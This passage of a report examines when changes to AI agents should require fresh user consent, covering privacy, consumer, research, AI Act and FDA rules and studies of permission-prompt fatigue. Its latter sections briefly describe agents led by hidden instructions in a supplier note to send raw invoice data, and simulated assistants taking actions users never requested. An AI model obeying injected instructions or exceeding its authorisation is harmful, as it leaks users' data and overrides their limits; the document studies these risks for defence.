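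The last column looks good partly because the envelope suits the example. If the list left out prompt edits, the user would be asked for consent unnecessarily, and if it accepted any host, the mail could go to a stranger's machines. The rule requires the difficult judgement when approval is granted instead of when the change is made, much as regulators of medical software can approve some future changes in advance. Few employees would write such a list, so most would get one from the developer or their administrator. Zhang and Zhang offer no general method for choosing the ceiling, which protects little if it is too high and interrupts useful work if it is too low.

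The envelope also works only for changes that someone reports to the monitor. In the mailbox example, the software company, the laboratory and the operator of the tool server would all have to report their changes truthfully.

Zhang and Zhang have not measured how often approvals stay in force after the agent they were meant for has changed, or how much their rule would burden users. They propose an experiment that repeats the same tasks before and after controlled changes. It would count how often the old approval persists, how often the changed agent exceeds it, how often a harmless change suspends it, and how often the user has to approve again. Until someone runs it, the three questions in the last column are only an illustration, and a user of a real assistant could face many more over a year.

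## What the law treats as a change needing new consent or assessment

Lawmakers and regulators had to decide which changes end an approval long before anyone proposed effect ceilings for AI agents. Privacy law and research ethics protect a person's decision about their own data or body, so that person must be asked again after a relevant change. Product-safety law relies on an assessment of the product, so a relevant change requires a new assessment but not the users' consent. An AI agent can fall under both kinds of law, or largely outside product-safety law.

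### A new purpose under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires an organisation to have one of six legal bases for using personal data. Consent is one of them, but a contract with the person or the organisation's "legitimate interests" can also serve, so clicking "Allow" on an OAuth screen is not necessarily consent under the GDPR. The employee with the mailbox assistant may not be able to give valid consent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, lists the imbalance of power between employer and employee among the reasons consent may not be free (*Consent under GDPR*, 2026). Her employer would probably need another legal basis.

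If an organisation relies on consent, that consent covers only the purposes the person agreed to. The EDPB's guidelines on consent give the example of a cable TV network that records what its subscribers watch, with their consent, to suggest films. If the network later wants to let other companies use this data for targeted advertising, it needs new consent, even though it collects no new data.

The purpose test also allows many changes without new consent, because one consent can cover many different operations that serve the same purpose. The organisation writes the description of that purpose. The EDPB rejects vague descriptions such as "improving user experience", but "helping you answer your email" is fairly specific. A new model or a reworded system prompt still serves that purpose. A tool that sends the replies arguably does too, although that is the change the employee would most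 want to know about.

New recipients do not always require new consent either. According to the EDPB, a consent request must name any other organisation that wants to rely on the same consent. It need not name processors, which handle data only on another organisation's behalf. People must still be able to find out about processors elsewhere, at least by category. A developer that hires a second AI laboratory as a processor may therefore need no fresh consent under the GDPR, while Apple's rule on third-party AI would require an iPhone app to ask for permission.

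When an organisation collected the data on a basis other than consent, the GDPR requires it to assess whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. The organisation must consider the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences for people, and safeguards such as encryption. If the purposes are compatible, it must inform people before the new processing starts, but it does not have to ask for their consent.

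### When a notice is enough

*Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* (2017), by the EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, explains which changes an organisation must announce. Whether a change is material depends on its impact on people and how much it would surprise them. An organisation must always announce a new purpose, a new controller (the organisation responsible for the data) or a change in how people can exercise their rights, but it need not announce spelling corrections.

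The Article 29 Working Party expected most people to do no more than glance at such notices. It therefore wanted organisations to send an email or show a pop-up devoted to the change and explaining its likely effect. If the change is fundamental, such as new categories of recipients or transfers to a country outside the EU, organisations should tell people well in advance so that they have time to withdraw consent or object. This resembles the notice-and-opt-out approach that Anthropic took with auto mode, except that under the guidelines the notice period depends on what is fair to the person.

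Telling people to check the privacy policy themselves is not enough, and it is unfair under the guidelines. According to Mondaq, the Belgian data protection authority criticised a platform in decision 51/2025 whose policy required users to check regularly for changes. Urban VPN left its existing users in much the same position when it began collecting their AI chats.

Even a good notice does not make every change lawful. According to the Article 29 Working Party, transparency does not "whitewash" processing that has become completely different in nature, and the organisation still needs a legal basis for what it now does.

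### The FTC and data already collected

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead uses its power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices, so its cases usually begin with a promise the company made.

Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading courses, promised on its website not to sell, rent or loan customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In April 2003 it began renting out names, addresses, phone numbers and the age ranges and gender of customers' children to marketers. In June it rewrote the policy to allow this without telling existing customers, and it kept renting out information collected under the old policy until 1 July. When the FTC took action, the agency's consumer protection director said, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played." The FTC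 described the action as the first to challenge a company over a material change to its privacy policy.

The FTC charged the company with two deceptive practices, making false promises in its original policy and failing to announce the change as it had said it would. It also charged that applying the new policy to old data was unfair. Under American law, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. A company could therefore act unfairly by changing its rules retroactively even if it had intended to keep its original promises.

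Gateway settled without admitting a violation and gave up the $4,608 it had earned. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2004) explains that the company had to get customers' opt-in consent before applying any future material change to information it already held. The order bound only Gateway, but it showed other companies what the FTC would pursue. Such a settlement normally sets no binding precedent for courts.

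The cut-off date in the order suits a mailing list, which a company collects once and then holds. An AI assistant with access to a mailbox keeps collecting emails. If its developer changed its policy in June, a rule like Gateway's would protect the emails the assistant had already copied, but it might not protect those that arrived in July. Yet the employee granted access only once, under the old policy. When an approval gives ongoing access, the date of the approval would be a better cut-off than the date of collection.

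In February 2024 the FTC applied the same reasoning to AI. Its post *AI (and other) Companies* warned that companies short of training data might be tempted to rewrite their privacy policies so they could train on customer data. The FTC said it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to start sharing data with third parties or using it to train AI if it tells people only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. The post cited Gateway and a 2023 case against a genetic testing company, which Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Guidelines on Using Consumer Data for New AI Projects* identifies as 1Health.io.

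The warning is an FTC staff blog post, not a rule, and the agency has since changed its approach. It removed at least three other posts about AI in 2025 (reported in Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*), but the 2024 warning appears to have still been online in May 2026. In *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, DiResta (2026) says the agency still pursues companies that deceive consumers but has become reluctant to restrict AI products themselves. In December 2025, for instance, it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, because the complaint had not shown a violation.

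A case the FTC filed on 30 March 2026 fits this description. The agency alleged that the dating service OkCupid gave an AI company nearly three million user photos in 2014, although it had promised users a chance to opt out of any sharing its privacy policy did not cover. The complaint contains one charge of deception and none of unfairness, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FTC’s OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints*. OkCupid and its owner neither admitted nor denied the allegations, as Hudson Cook notes. The case shows that the FTC will still act on a broken promise about AI, but not whether the current FTC would repeat the unfairness charge it made against Gateway. *A Legal Guide to Privacy and Data Security 2026* still recommends opt-in consent before a company uses old data in a materially different way.

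In July 2026 the FTC also proposed a policy statement under which an AI company may be deceiving consumers if it steers a system's answers towards undisclosed goals that consumers would not expect. According to DiResta, a company can avoid this by disclosing the goal clearly, but putting it in the small print of its terms is not enough. If the FTC adopts the statement, it could cover a system prompt edit that secretly favours a sponsor, even if the company uses no data in a new way.

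### New findings in medical research

Studies with human participants can last for years, and the risks may turn out to be different from those on the consent form. The Common Rule, the main US regulation on such research, requires the form to include, where appropriate, a promise that researchers will tell participants about significant new findings that may affect their willingness to continue.

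This duty to inform does not always require a new signature. An ethics committee (in the US, an institutional review board) normally decides whether a conversation or letter is enough or whether participants should sign a revised form. If researchers discover that a trial drug can damage the liver, they will usually ask people still taking it to consent again. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not require fresh consent from people who have finished taking part, or from current participants whom the change will not affect.

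Guidelines from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences go further. They call for researchers to renew consent after a substantive change in a study's conditions or procedures, or when new information could affect participants' willingness to stay. In long studies, researchers should also check at set intervals that participants still want to continue, even if nothing has changed.

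Two features of these rules would suit AI agents. First, new knowledge can be enough by itself. Suppose researchers discover that the assistant's model obeys instructions hidden in calendar invitations. Every fingerprint still matches, but the employee might no longer want the assistant to read her invitations. Second, a committee judges what participants need to hear, so the decision isn't left only to researchers who want to keep them in the study. Most software developers decide for themselves what their users need to hear.

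### A waiting period after a refusal

The rules so far require organisations to ask or inform people, but the EU is also considering a limit on how soon they can ask again. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that when a person refuses a request, the service should wait at least six months before asking again for the same purpose. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws, and mainly targets cookie banners, which ask for permission to store or read information on a person's device.

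Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that on 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on a four-month wait before services can ask about cookies again. Germany thought three months were enough and wanted exceptions that would let services ask sooner, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The Polish business confederation Lewiatan (2026) joined other business groups in asking for changes to the original six-month wait.

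None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it negotiate a final text with the Council. The Council wants to keep the rule in a directive, which each country has to turn into national law, so its text would give member states another 24 months after the directive takes effect (Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*).

Much would depend on the meaning of "the same purpose", which the law firm Osborne Clarke expects to be hard to interpret for services with several partly distinct functions. A broad reading could block useful requests. For example, a company that had stopped sharing data with advertisers could not immediately ask again for consent from people who had refused it. A narrow reading would let companies reword the purpose and ask again the next day. The rule concerns information on the person's own device, so it would also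 do little about an agent that keeps asking for access to mail on Google's servers.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or serve as safety components in regulated products. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements that include accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight.

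A "substantial modification" after the system is on the market requires a new assessment. Under Article 3(23), a change counts if it meets both of these conditions:

1. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment.
2. It affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or it alters the intended purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

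Whether the provider planned a change therefore matters as much as the size of the change. Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after sale, changes to the system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will continue to comply. A general statement that "the model may change" does not exempt the provider from all later assessments.

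The definition does not depend on which component changes. A recruitment tool's provider could affect its compliance by replacing the model with one that ranks applicants less accurately, or by editing the system prompt so that the tool rejects applicants without a recruiter's involvement. A company using an ordinary email assistant may also take on a provider's duties if it instructs the assistant to rank job applications, because that may make the assistant a high-risk system.

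For most uses on the Act's list of high-risk areas, the provider assesses its own system. The person deciding whether a change is substantial therefore works for the company that would have to pay for a new assessment. Authorities can check the decision later, and the company risks a fine if the decision was wrong.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which postponed them, took effect in July 2026, but the part on consent requests has not. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Systems sold before those dates generally come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly, so an update can bring an old system under the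 Act for the first time.

### Planned updates to medical devices

The FDA has more experience regulating software that changes than the AI Act's authorities do. Many medical devices reach the US market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer must submit again if it makes a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or a major change to its intended use.

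The manufacturer first decides whether a change needs a new submission and documents that decision. Under FDA guidance on software, a change made only to strengthen cybersecurity or to restore the device to its cleared specifications usually doesn't need one. A change that introduces a new risk of significant harm, or that significantly affects clinical performance, usually does need one. Retraining an AI model can easily have a significant effect on clinical performance, so a manufacturer that wanted to retrain every few months could spend much of its time waiting for FDA review.

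In 2022 Congress wrote the predetermined change control plan into law. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews both. In its guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA recommends that the plan have three parts: a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without another submission, as long as it follows the protocol.

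The FDA had already explained the idea in a 2019 discussion paper, using an imaginary device for intensive care. The software reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects the onset of dangerous instability.

- *Permitted change.* The manufacturer may retrain the algorithm to produce fewer false alarms.
- *Test.* It compares the new version with the old one, using methods for collecting, labelling and analysing patient data that it set out in advance.
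- *Limit.* The new version must be at least as good at detecting real emergencies.
- *Outside the plan.* The manufacturer discovers that the algorithm can predict instability 15 minutes before it begins. This would be a new claim, so the FDA would have to review it, even if the predictions were good.

The last case shows why good test results are not enough. Doctors respond differently to a prediction than to an alarm about something already happening, and nobody has assessed how a prediction would affect care.

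A plan for the mailbox assistant could follow the same pattern. It could allow new versions of the laboratory's model, provided each is tested on the 200 emails and attempts no more unapproved actions than the old one, and it could exclude sending. This would be a transition envelope with a performance limit. But the FDA has specialists who can reject a plan that allows too much, while an employee usually has only the developer's word that the plan is reasonable.

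### What the tests would catch

The table below applies each test to three of the changes discussed earlier. The first four rows concern the mailbox assistant, to which the research rule applies only by analogy. The last two rows assume a high-risk system and a medical device.

| Test | New model version from the same laboratory | New tool that can act, such as "send" | Edited prompt that makes the system act unasked |
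|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR consent: is the purpose new? | No | Unclear, because sending may serve the same purpose | Probably not |
| EU notice: is the change material or surprising? | Only if it noticeably affects her | Yes, by notice | Probably, by notice |
| FTC: does it materially change an earlier promise? | Only if the company made a promise about the model | Yes, if the company promised only to draft | Yes, if the company promised to wait for her request |
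| Research ethics: could it affect willingness to continue? | Yes, if tests reveal a new risk | Yes | Possibly |
| AI Act: does it affect compliance or intended purpose, without prior planning? | Yes, if accuracy or robustness suffers | Yes, if it weakens human oversight | Yes, if it weakens oversight or changes the purpose |
| FDA: could it significantly affect safety or effectiveness? | Often, unless an authorised plan covers it | Often | Yes, if it could change clinical performance |

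A new model is most likely to count as a change under the two product-safety tests, because they require somebody to find out how it performs. But those tests don't usually apply to the mailbox assistant, which is not a medical device or, in ordinary use, a high-risk system. If the assistant's purpose and recipients stay the same and its developer has promised nothing about the model, the laboratory can probably replace the model legally without anyone asking the employee, and perhaps without telling her.

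A developer could give her more protection by promising to ask before it changes suppliers or lets the assistant send mail. In the United States, the FTC could then treat a silent change as deception. But companies have little reason to make such promises. After the OkCupid case, ArentFox Schiff advised them to avoid statements such as "we never" unless they were sure such claims would stay true until the next privacy policy update.

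## Evidence that people stop reading consent requests

A request for fresh consent protects people only if they think about it. The median time on Kadaboina's acceptance screen was four seconds, which suggests that many people don't. But people can click quickly for several reasons, and asking less often would remove only some of them.

### Why people click without reading

Habituation is a weakening response to something that recurs. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) explain the usual theory in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. People form a mental model of a warning when they first see it and unconsciously compare later warnings with it. If a new warning seems to match, they rely on the model and pay less attention to the screen. Their attention partly recovers after a break.

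Rational neglect, by contrast, is a decision not to read. Suppose reading a prompt takes ten seconds, and one prompt in 1,000 would lead to a mistake that takes an hour to repair. Reading all 1,000 would take almost three hours to avoid one hour of repair, so a sensible person might skip them. The same person should read them if the mistake could destroy the only copy of something.

Pressure to finish a task can also lead people to approve consent requests without reading them, even when they haven't seen repeated prompts. Someone with a deadline in an hour may approve the first prompt of the day unread because the task can't continue until they respond.

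Finally, people may read a request without understanding it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The prompt looks routine, but approving it allows all the code in the script to run, and the prompt doesn't show that code.

The same paper examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, including a few of those 80, the prompt showed a command without an explanation of what it would do to the files. The paper attributes the automatic approvals to fatigue, but it also describes users who accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session, a choice closer to rational neglect than to habituation.

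### Android's permission screens

Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, tested whether users looked at the list of permissions that early Android showed at installation. They surveyed 308 Android users online. They also interviewed another 25 and watched them choose and install an app on their own phones. The researchers did not mention permissions beforehand.

In both studies, about 17 percent of participants looked at the permissions. Of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could assess during the installation, ten knew about the permissions list but didn't look at it, and ten had never noticed it. Three of those who knew about it said without being asked that they used to look but had stopped, which fits habituation. Habituation less easily explains the ten who had never noticed the list, two of whom knew they were accepting something but thought it was legal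 terms.

Many people who did look would not have understood what they saw. Each survey participant answered three questions about what particular permissions allowed, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. The scoring was strict, since an answer that missed any correct option counted as wrong, and about half of all answers included at least one correct option. But when interviewers asked a simpler question, whether an app on the participant's own phone could send text messages, only 9 of 25 people answered correctly, which is no better than guessing.

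Felt and colleagues point out that people can't tell what an app is unable to do unless they know which permissions it lacks. Re-consent has a similar difficulty, because the notice "This assistant can now send email" is informative only to someone who remembers that it couldn't before.

The permission list did influence some people. Five of the 25 people interviewed could give details of a time when permissions had put them off an app. Two of the five understood permissions very poorly, so they had acted on a warning without knowing what it meant. In the survey, 57 percent claimed to have rejected an app over its permissions, but people tend to exaggerate how careful they are.

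### Browser warnings that people obey

By 2013 many security researchers had concluded that users ignore warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) checked this against 25.4 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed during ordinary browsing. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the page. An SSL warning means the browser can't confirm a site's identity.

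| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL warning | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Five of the six warnings stopped most people. They filled the whole page and appeared rarely for most users, and those in the first two rows were almost always right. SSL warnings often result from a badly configured server, so clicking through them can be reasonable.

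The two SSL figures differ partly because Firefox by default saved a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning at every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a person who turns back from one site with a faulty certificate and visits another such site nine times. This person would click through one of two warnings in Firefox (50 percent) and nine of ten in Chrome (90 percent).

Chrome's data also show signs of fatigue. Its most common SSL error had the highest click-through rate, 82 percent, compared with 57 percent for expired certificates. About half of the clicks on the common error came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. This is a correlation, and the differences may arise because the two errors occur on different kinds of site, although Firefox's data gave little support to that explanation.

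A browser warning can also succeed without being understood, because the safe choice is the same for nearly everyone. According to eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings*, researchers at Google and the University of Pennsylvania found that far more people took the safe option when the design steered them towards it, but few understood the threat. Steering people this way is much less useful for consent, which is meant to find out what a particular person wants.

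### What repetition does to attention

Habits can carry over from one kind of dialog to another, so a person can be habituated to a consent request they have never seen before. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording and buttons that emphasised a free choice made people less likely to agree. People agreed more readily the more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, presumably because years of such agreements had taught them to click "accept".

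In the brain-imaging study *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time a person saw a warning, and further after that. But a weaker visual response doesn't prove that the person will make a worse decision, and laboratory participants see far more warnings in an hour than they would at home.

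Vance and colleagues first tracked people's brain activity and eye movements as they viewed warnings over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined during the week and recovered only partly between days. They then ran a three-week field experiment in which people saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their own devices. Adherence to the warnings fell substantially over the three weeks, but much less among people whose warnings kept changing in appearance, with a symbol or a red background added, for example. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) puts the benefit of such changes at 20 percent.

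The same article describes an earlier online experiment that is relevant to changed terms. Participants saw one dialog many times in quick succession, and then its text changed. Only 14 percent noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up that varied how often the dialog appeared, showing it more often cut the share who noticed to about a third.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

The largest experiment on prompts from AI agents comes from Anthropic, which published it in August 2026 when it announced auto mode as the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly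 dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the person had approved, while people refused 6 that the classifier had allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

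| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People therefore added little protection beyond the classifier. They caught about 5 percent of the 116 commands that it missed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

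Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5 percent of those shown after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This looks like habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic also does not explain how the vendor chose when to show it, and the testers who had already answered 50 prompts by then may have been faster and less careful from the start.

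The other, more important reservation is that about 83 percent approved the command even early in a session. Repetition within the session may explain a fall of 12 percentage points, but most of the failure was present before repetition could have much effect. Testers may have brought a habit of approving from their normal work, wanted to finish the task, failed to recognise the danger, or felt that nothing was at stake.

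The participants had nothing at stake, and earlier research shows how much this can matter. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study of SSL warnings in which 46 percent of participants later said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to complete the task. In another study, 53 percent of all participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, but only 36 percent of those using their own passwords did. Developers working on their own code would probably refuse more than 13.6 percent of clearly dangerous commands, although nobody knows how many more.

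Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it makes the classifier and sells the product. The same announcement promotes auto mode as a way to let Claude work longer without interruption. The comparison also favours the classifier, which was built to catch this type of command. An earlier version did worse on Anthropic's 52 real cases, where it had to judge what the user had authorised. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, accepted that confirmation fatigue is real but noted that the classifier still let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through.

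Data from people working on real projects point the same way. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work, so the gap does not measure how well they read the prompts.

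### What a 97 percent approval rate can and can't show

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, up from the 93 percent it reported earlier in the year. Anthropic takes the figure as a sign that many people click by reflex. The number alone can't show this, because most prompts concern routine commands that a careful reader would approve too.

An approval rate alone can't show whether users read the prompts. Two users could each receive 1,000 prompts, 30 of them harmful, and approve 970. One might read everything and refuse the 30 harmful prompts, while the other refuses 30 at random and lets about 29 of the harmful ones through. Telling these users apart requires knowing which prompts deserved a refusal, which is why the vendor's planted command is better evidence than millions of ordinary clicks.

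Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they clearly can still say no to Claude. But the comparison with permission prompts is of limited help, because the two differ in more than how often they appear. A plan concerns how to do the work, which users know and care about, and they may reject one because they would prefer a different approach.

Users' settings are stronger evidence that prompts annoy people. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets Claude run certain shell commands without asking. Anthropic says that 5 percent allow any command and another 43 percent have rules that are nearly as broad, like the Python rules that auto mode suspends. It does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. It puts the growth at roughly five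 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

A person who writes a standing rule won't read any of the prompts it covers. The rule alone isn't enough to tell whether they wrote it out of exhaustion or because they had set Claude up somewhere it could do little damage.

### Eighteen requests in plain language

People did much better in an experiment by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6 percent of the excessive ones and allowed 94.1 percent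 of the necessary ones.

Even that figure may understate their attention. Most of them let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. The call counted as excessive because nobody had requested it, but many travellers would welcome it. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68 percent.

Several differences could explain the gap from Anthropic's 13.6 percent. Yan's participants saw 18 requests rather than 50 or more, and the requests were in plain language. More than a third of the actions went too far, so participants had frequent reason to stay alert. The actions were also milder. Nothing was at stake in either experiment, so artificial conditions can't fully explain the testers' poor result.

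Yan also found that people who receive fewer prompts do not necessarily answer them more carefully. A second group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data, and mostly chose "ask". They received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet approved 67 percent of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40 percent in the group that decided on everything. Yan recruited part of the second group later, and its members saw different prompts depending on their rules, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of prompts. Still, the result suggests that repetition does not explain everything.

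### The reasons developers give

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents such as Claude Code, then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and about a fifth said they approve by default. People could choose more than one answer. A third also said they had become less careful over time.

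The interviews contain examples of all four causes. One developer's account fits habituation. They had worried about permissions at first but kept seeing similar requests, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another found that prompts defeated the purpose of a fast tool when "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Three relied on a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can damage, so they had a good reason to read less. A developer with three hours until a deadline planned to read nothing and test the result afterwards. One had approved an action, but the agent did something different from what the developer expected.

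Three quarters of respondents said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 percent said they do so when a request is unexpected. If this is true, people should notice a dangerous command among routine ones, but most of Anthropic's testers did not. The testers were different people in an artificial setting, but the survey answers are also unreliable. Seventy percent of respondents claimed to pay close attention to permissions, and developers with strong views on the subject were probably more likely to answer the survey.

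Salerno and colleagues warn against reading a series of approvals as a preference, because the person may only have been tired or in a hurry. The warning applies to any system that learns from past clicks which requests it can skip, since a person who has clicked "allow" forty times has not necessarily agreed that the agent may stop asking.

### Does this apply to re-consent?

No experiment appears to have tested whether people read a request for fresh consent after an app or agent has changed. The closest field evidence is weak. Kadaboina's four-second median doesn't show who would have refused worse terms. Maddock's browser extension lost 50,000 users after a new permission warning, but most of them may have already stopped using it.

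Re-consent requests are much rarer than the prompts in these studies. An assistant that asks about each new model might do so once a year, while Claude Code can ask dozens of times in an afternoon. The partial recovery that Vance and colleagues observed overnight suggests long gaps help, so the fall from 17 to 5 percent should not be applied to a yearly question. The browser warnings that most people obeyed were also rare.

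But the gap between requests about changes helps only if other dialogs don't fill it. The employee with the mailbox assistant may confirm twenty outgoing messages a day and then, in November, see a similar box saying that the assistant's mail tools have moved to another company. Böhme and Köpsell's result suggests that she will treat it like the other boxes. The number of similar-looking requests she gets from all her software matters more than how often she is asked about changes.

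Judging a change is also harder than judging a single action. Anthropic's testers had to recognise one clearly dangerous command, and Yan's participants could compare each action with a list of tasks. The employee has to remember what she approved months ago, understand what is different and guess how it will affect her. There is no single right answer, because another person might reasonably accept the same change. If she refuses, she may lose a tool she relies on, whereas refusing one command delays a developer by a few minutes.

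Carelessly approving a change to an assistant also has longer consequences than a developer's careless approval of a command, which permits only one action. An employee who approves a bad change may give the altered assistant access to her mailbox for another year.

An experiment on re-consent would need people who have used a real assistant for months. Researchers could ask some of them to approve a harmless update and others to approve a change that nearly all users reject when somebody explains it to them, such as sharing their mail with advertisers. Both requests would describe the change accurately. If both groups accepted equally often, the requests would be recording consent without protecting users. Researchers could also vary how many other prompts each person sees in the preceding weeks to measure how much of the problem is habituation.

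## Whom to ask, what to show and when not to ask

Most people look at a permission prompt for only a few seconds, so a request for fresh consent must make the important facts easy to find. It must also reach someone who can judge the change. Some requests aren't worth sending, because they take up attention without protecting anyone.

### What the request should show

An ordinary approval prompt describes only the next action, so it can hide a problem created by earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks harmless,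 so nothing in the prompt reveals that the file breaks the user's original limit.

Hossain and colleagues propose four principles for a better prompt:

- *Restate the original limits.* Quote the user's own restriction, so that they don't have to remember it.
- *Show the exact action.* Take the details from a trusted record instead of the agent's own description, and check again if they change after approval.
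- *State the combined consequence.* Explain in one statement what the action will do, given the steps that came before it.
- *Make every claim checkable.* Link the statement to the evidence, and show missing evidence as missing.

The same principles apply to a request about a changed agent. When the mailbox assistant gains its "send" tool, the request might read: "In March you allowed this assistant to save drafts, which you would check and send yourself. The new version can also send mail, so a client could receive a message before you have seen it. You can keep the current version." The request could link to the old and new tool definitions.

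A platform can restate the original limits only if it has saved them. If the mailbox is in Gmail, Google records a scope that covers both drafting and sending, so it can't remind the employee that she agreed only to drafts. The assistant's developer would have to store that limit separately.

To test the principles, Hossain and colleagues showed each of 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's limits.

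| What people saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 52 of 120 | 108 of 120 | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the original limits and a log of earlier steps | 39 of 120 | 105 of 120 | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 29 of 120 | 103 of 120 | 33.2 seconds |

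Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The third prompt added the original limits and the log together, so the study can't show which helped more. The benefit of organising the facts around the consequence is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the last prompt reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log prompt, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

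In a study where half the requests were harmful, people approved about a quarter of the harmful ones even with the best prompt. They would probably be less alert in ordinary use, where harmful changes are rare. The study also covered only single actions, not changes to an agent.

Hossain and colleagues warn that people may trust a confident summary even when it is wrong. This risk is greater with re-consent because the summary usually comes from a developer who wants the user to agree. The platform can reduce the risk by supplying some of the facts itself, such as the difference between two tool definitions.

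The request should also show whether the user can reverse the change. Salerno and colleagues found that software practitioners care whether they can undo an agent's action and work out afterwards what happened. An employee deciding whether to let her assistant keep memories would want to know whether turning the feature off deletes them.

### Asking only about the part that changed

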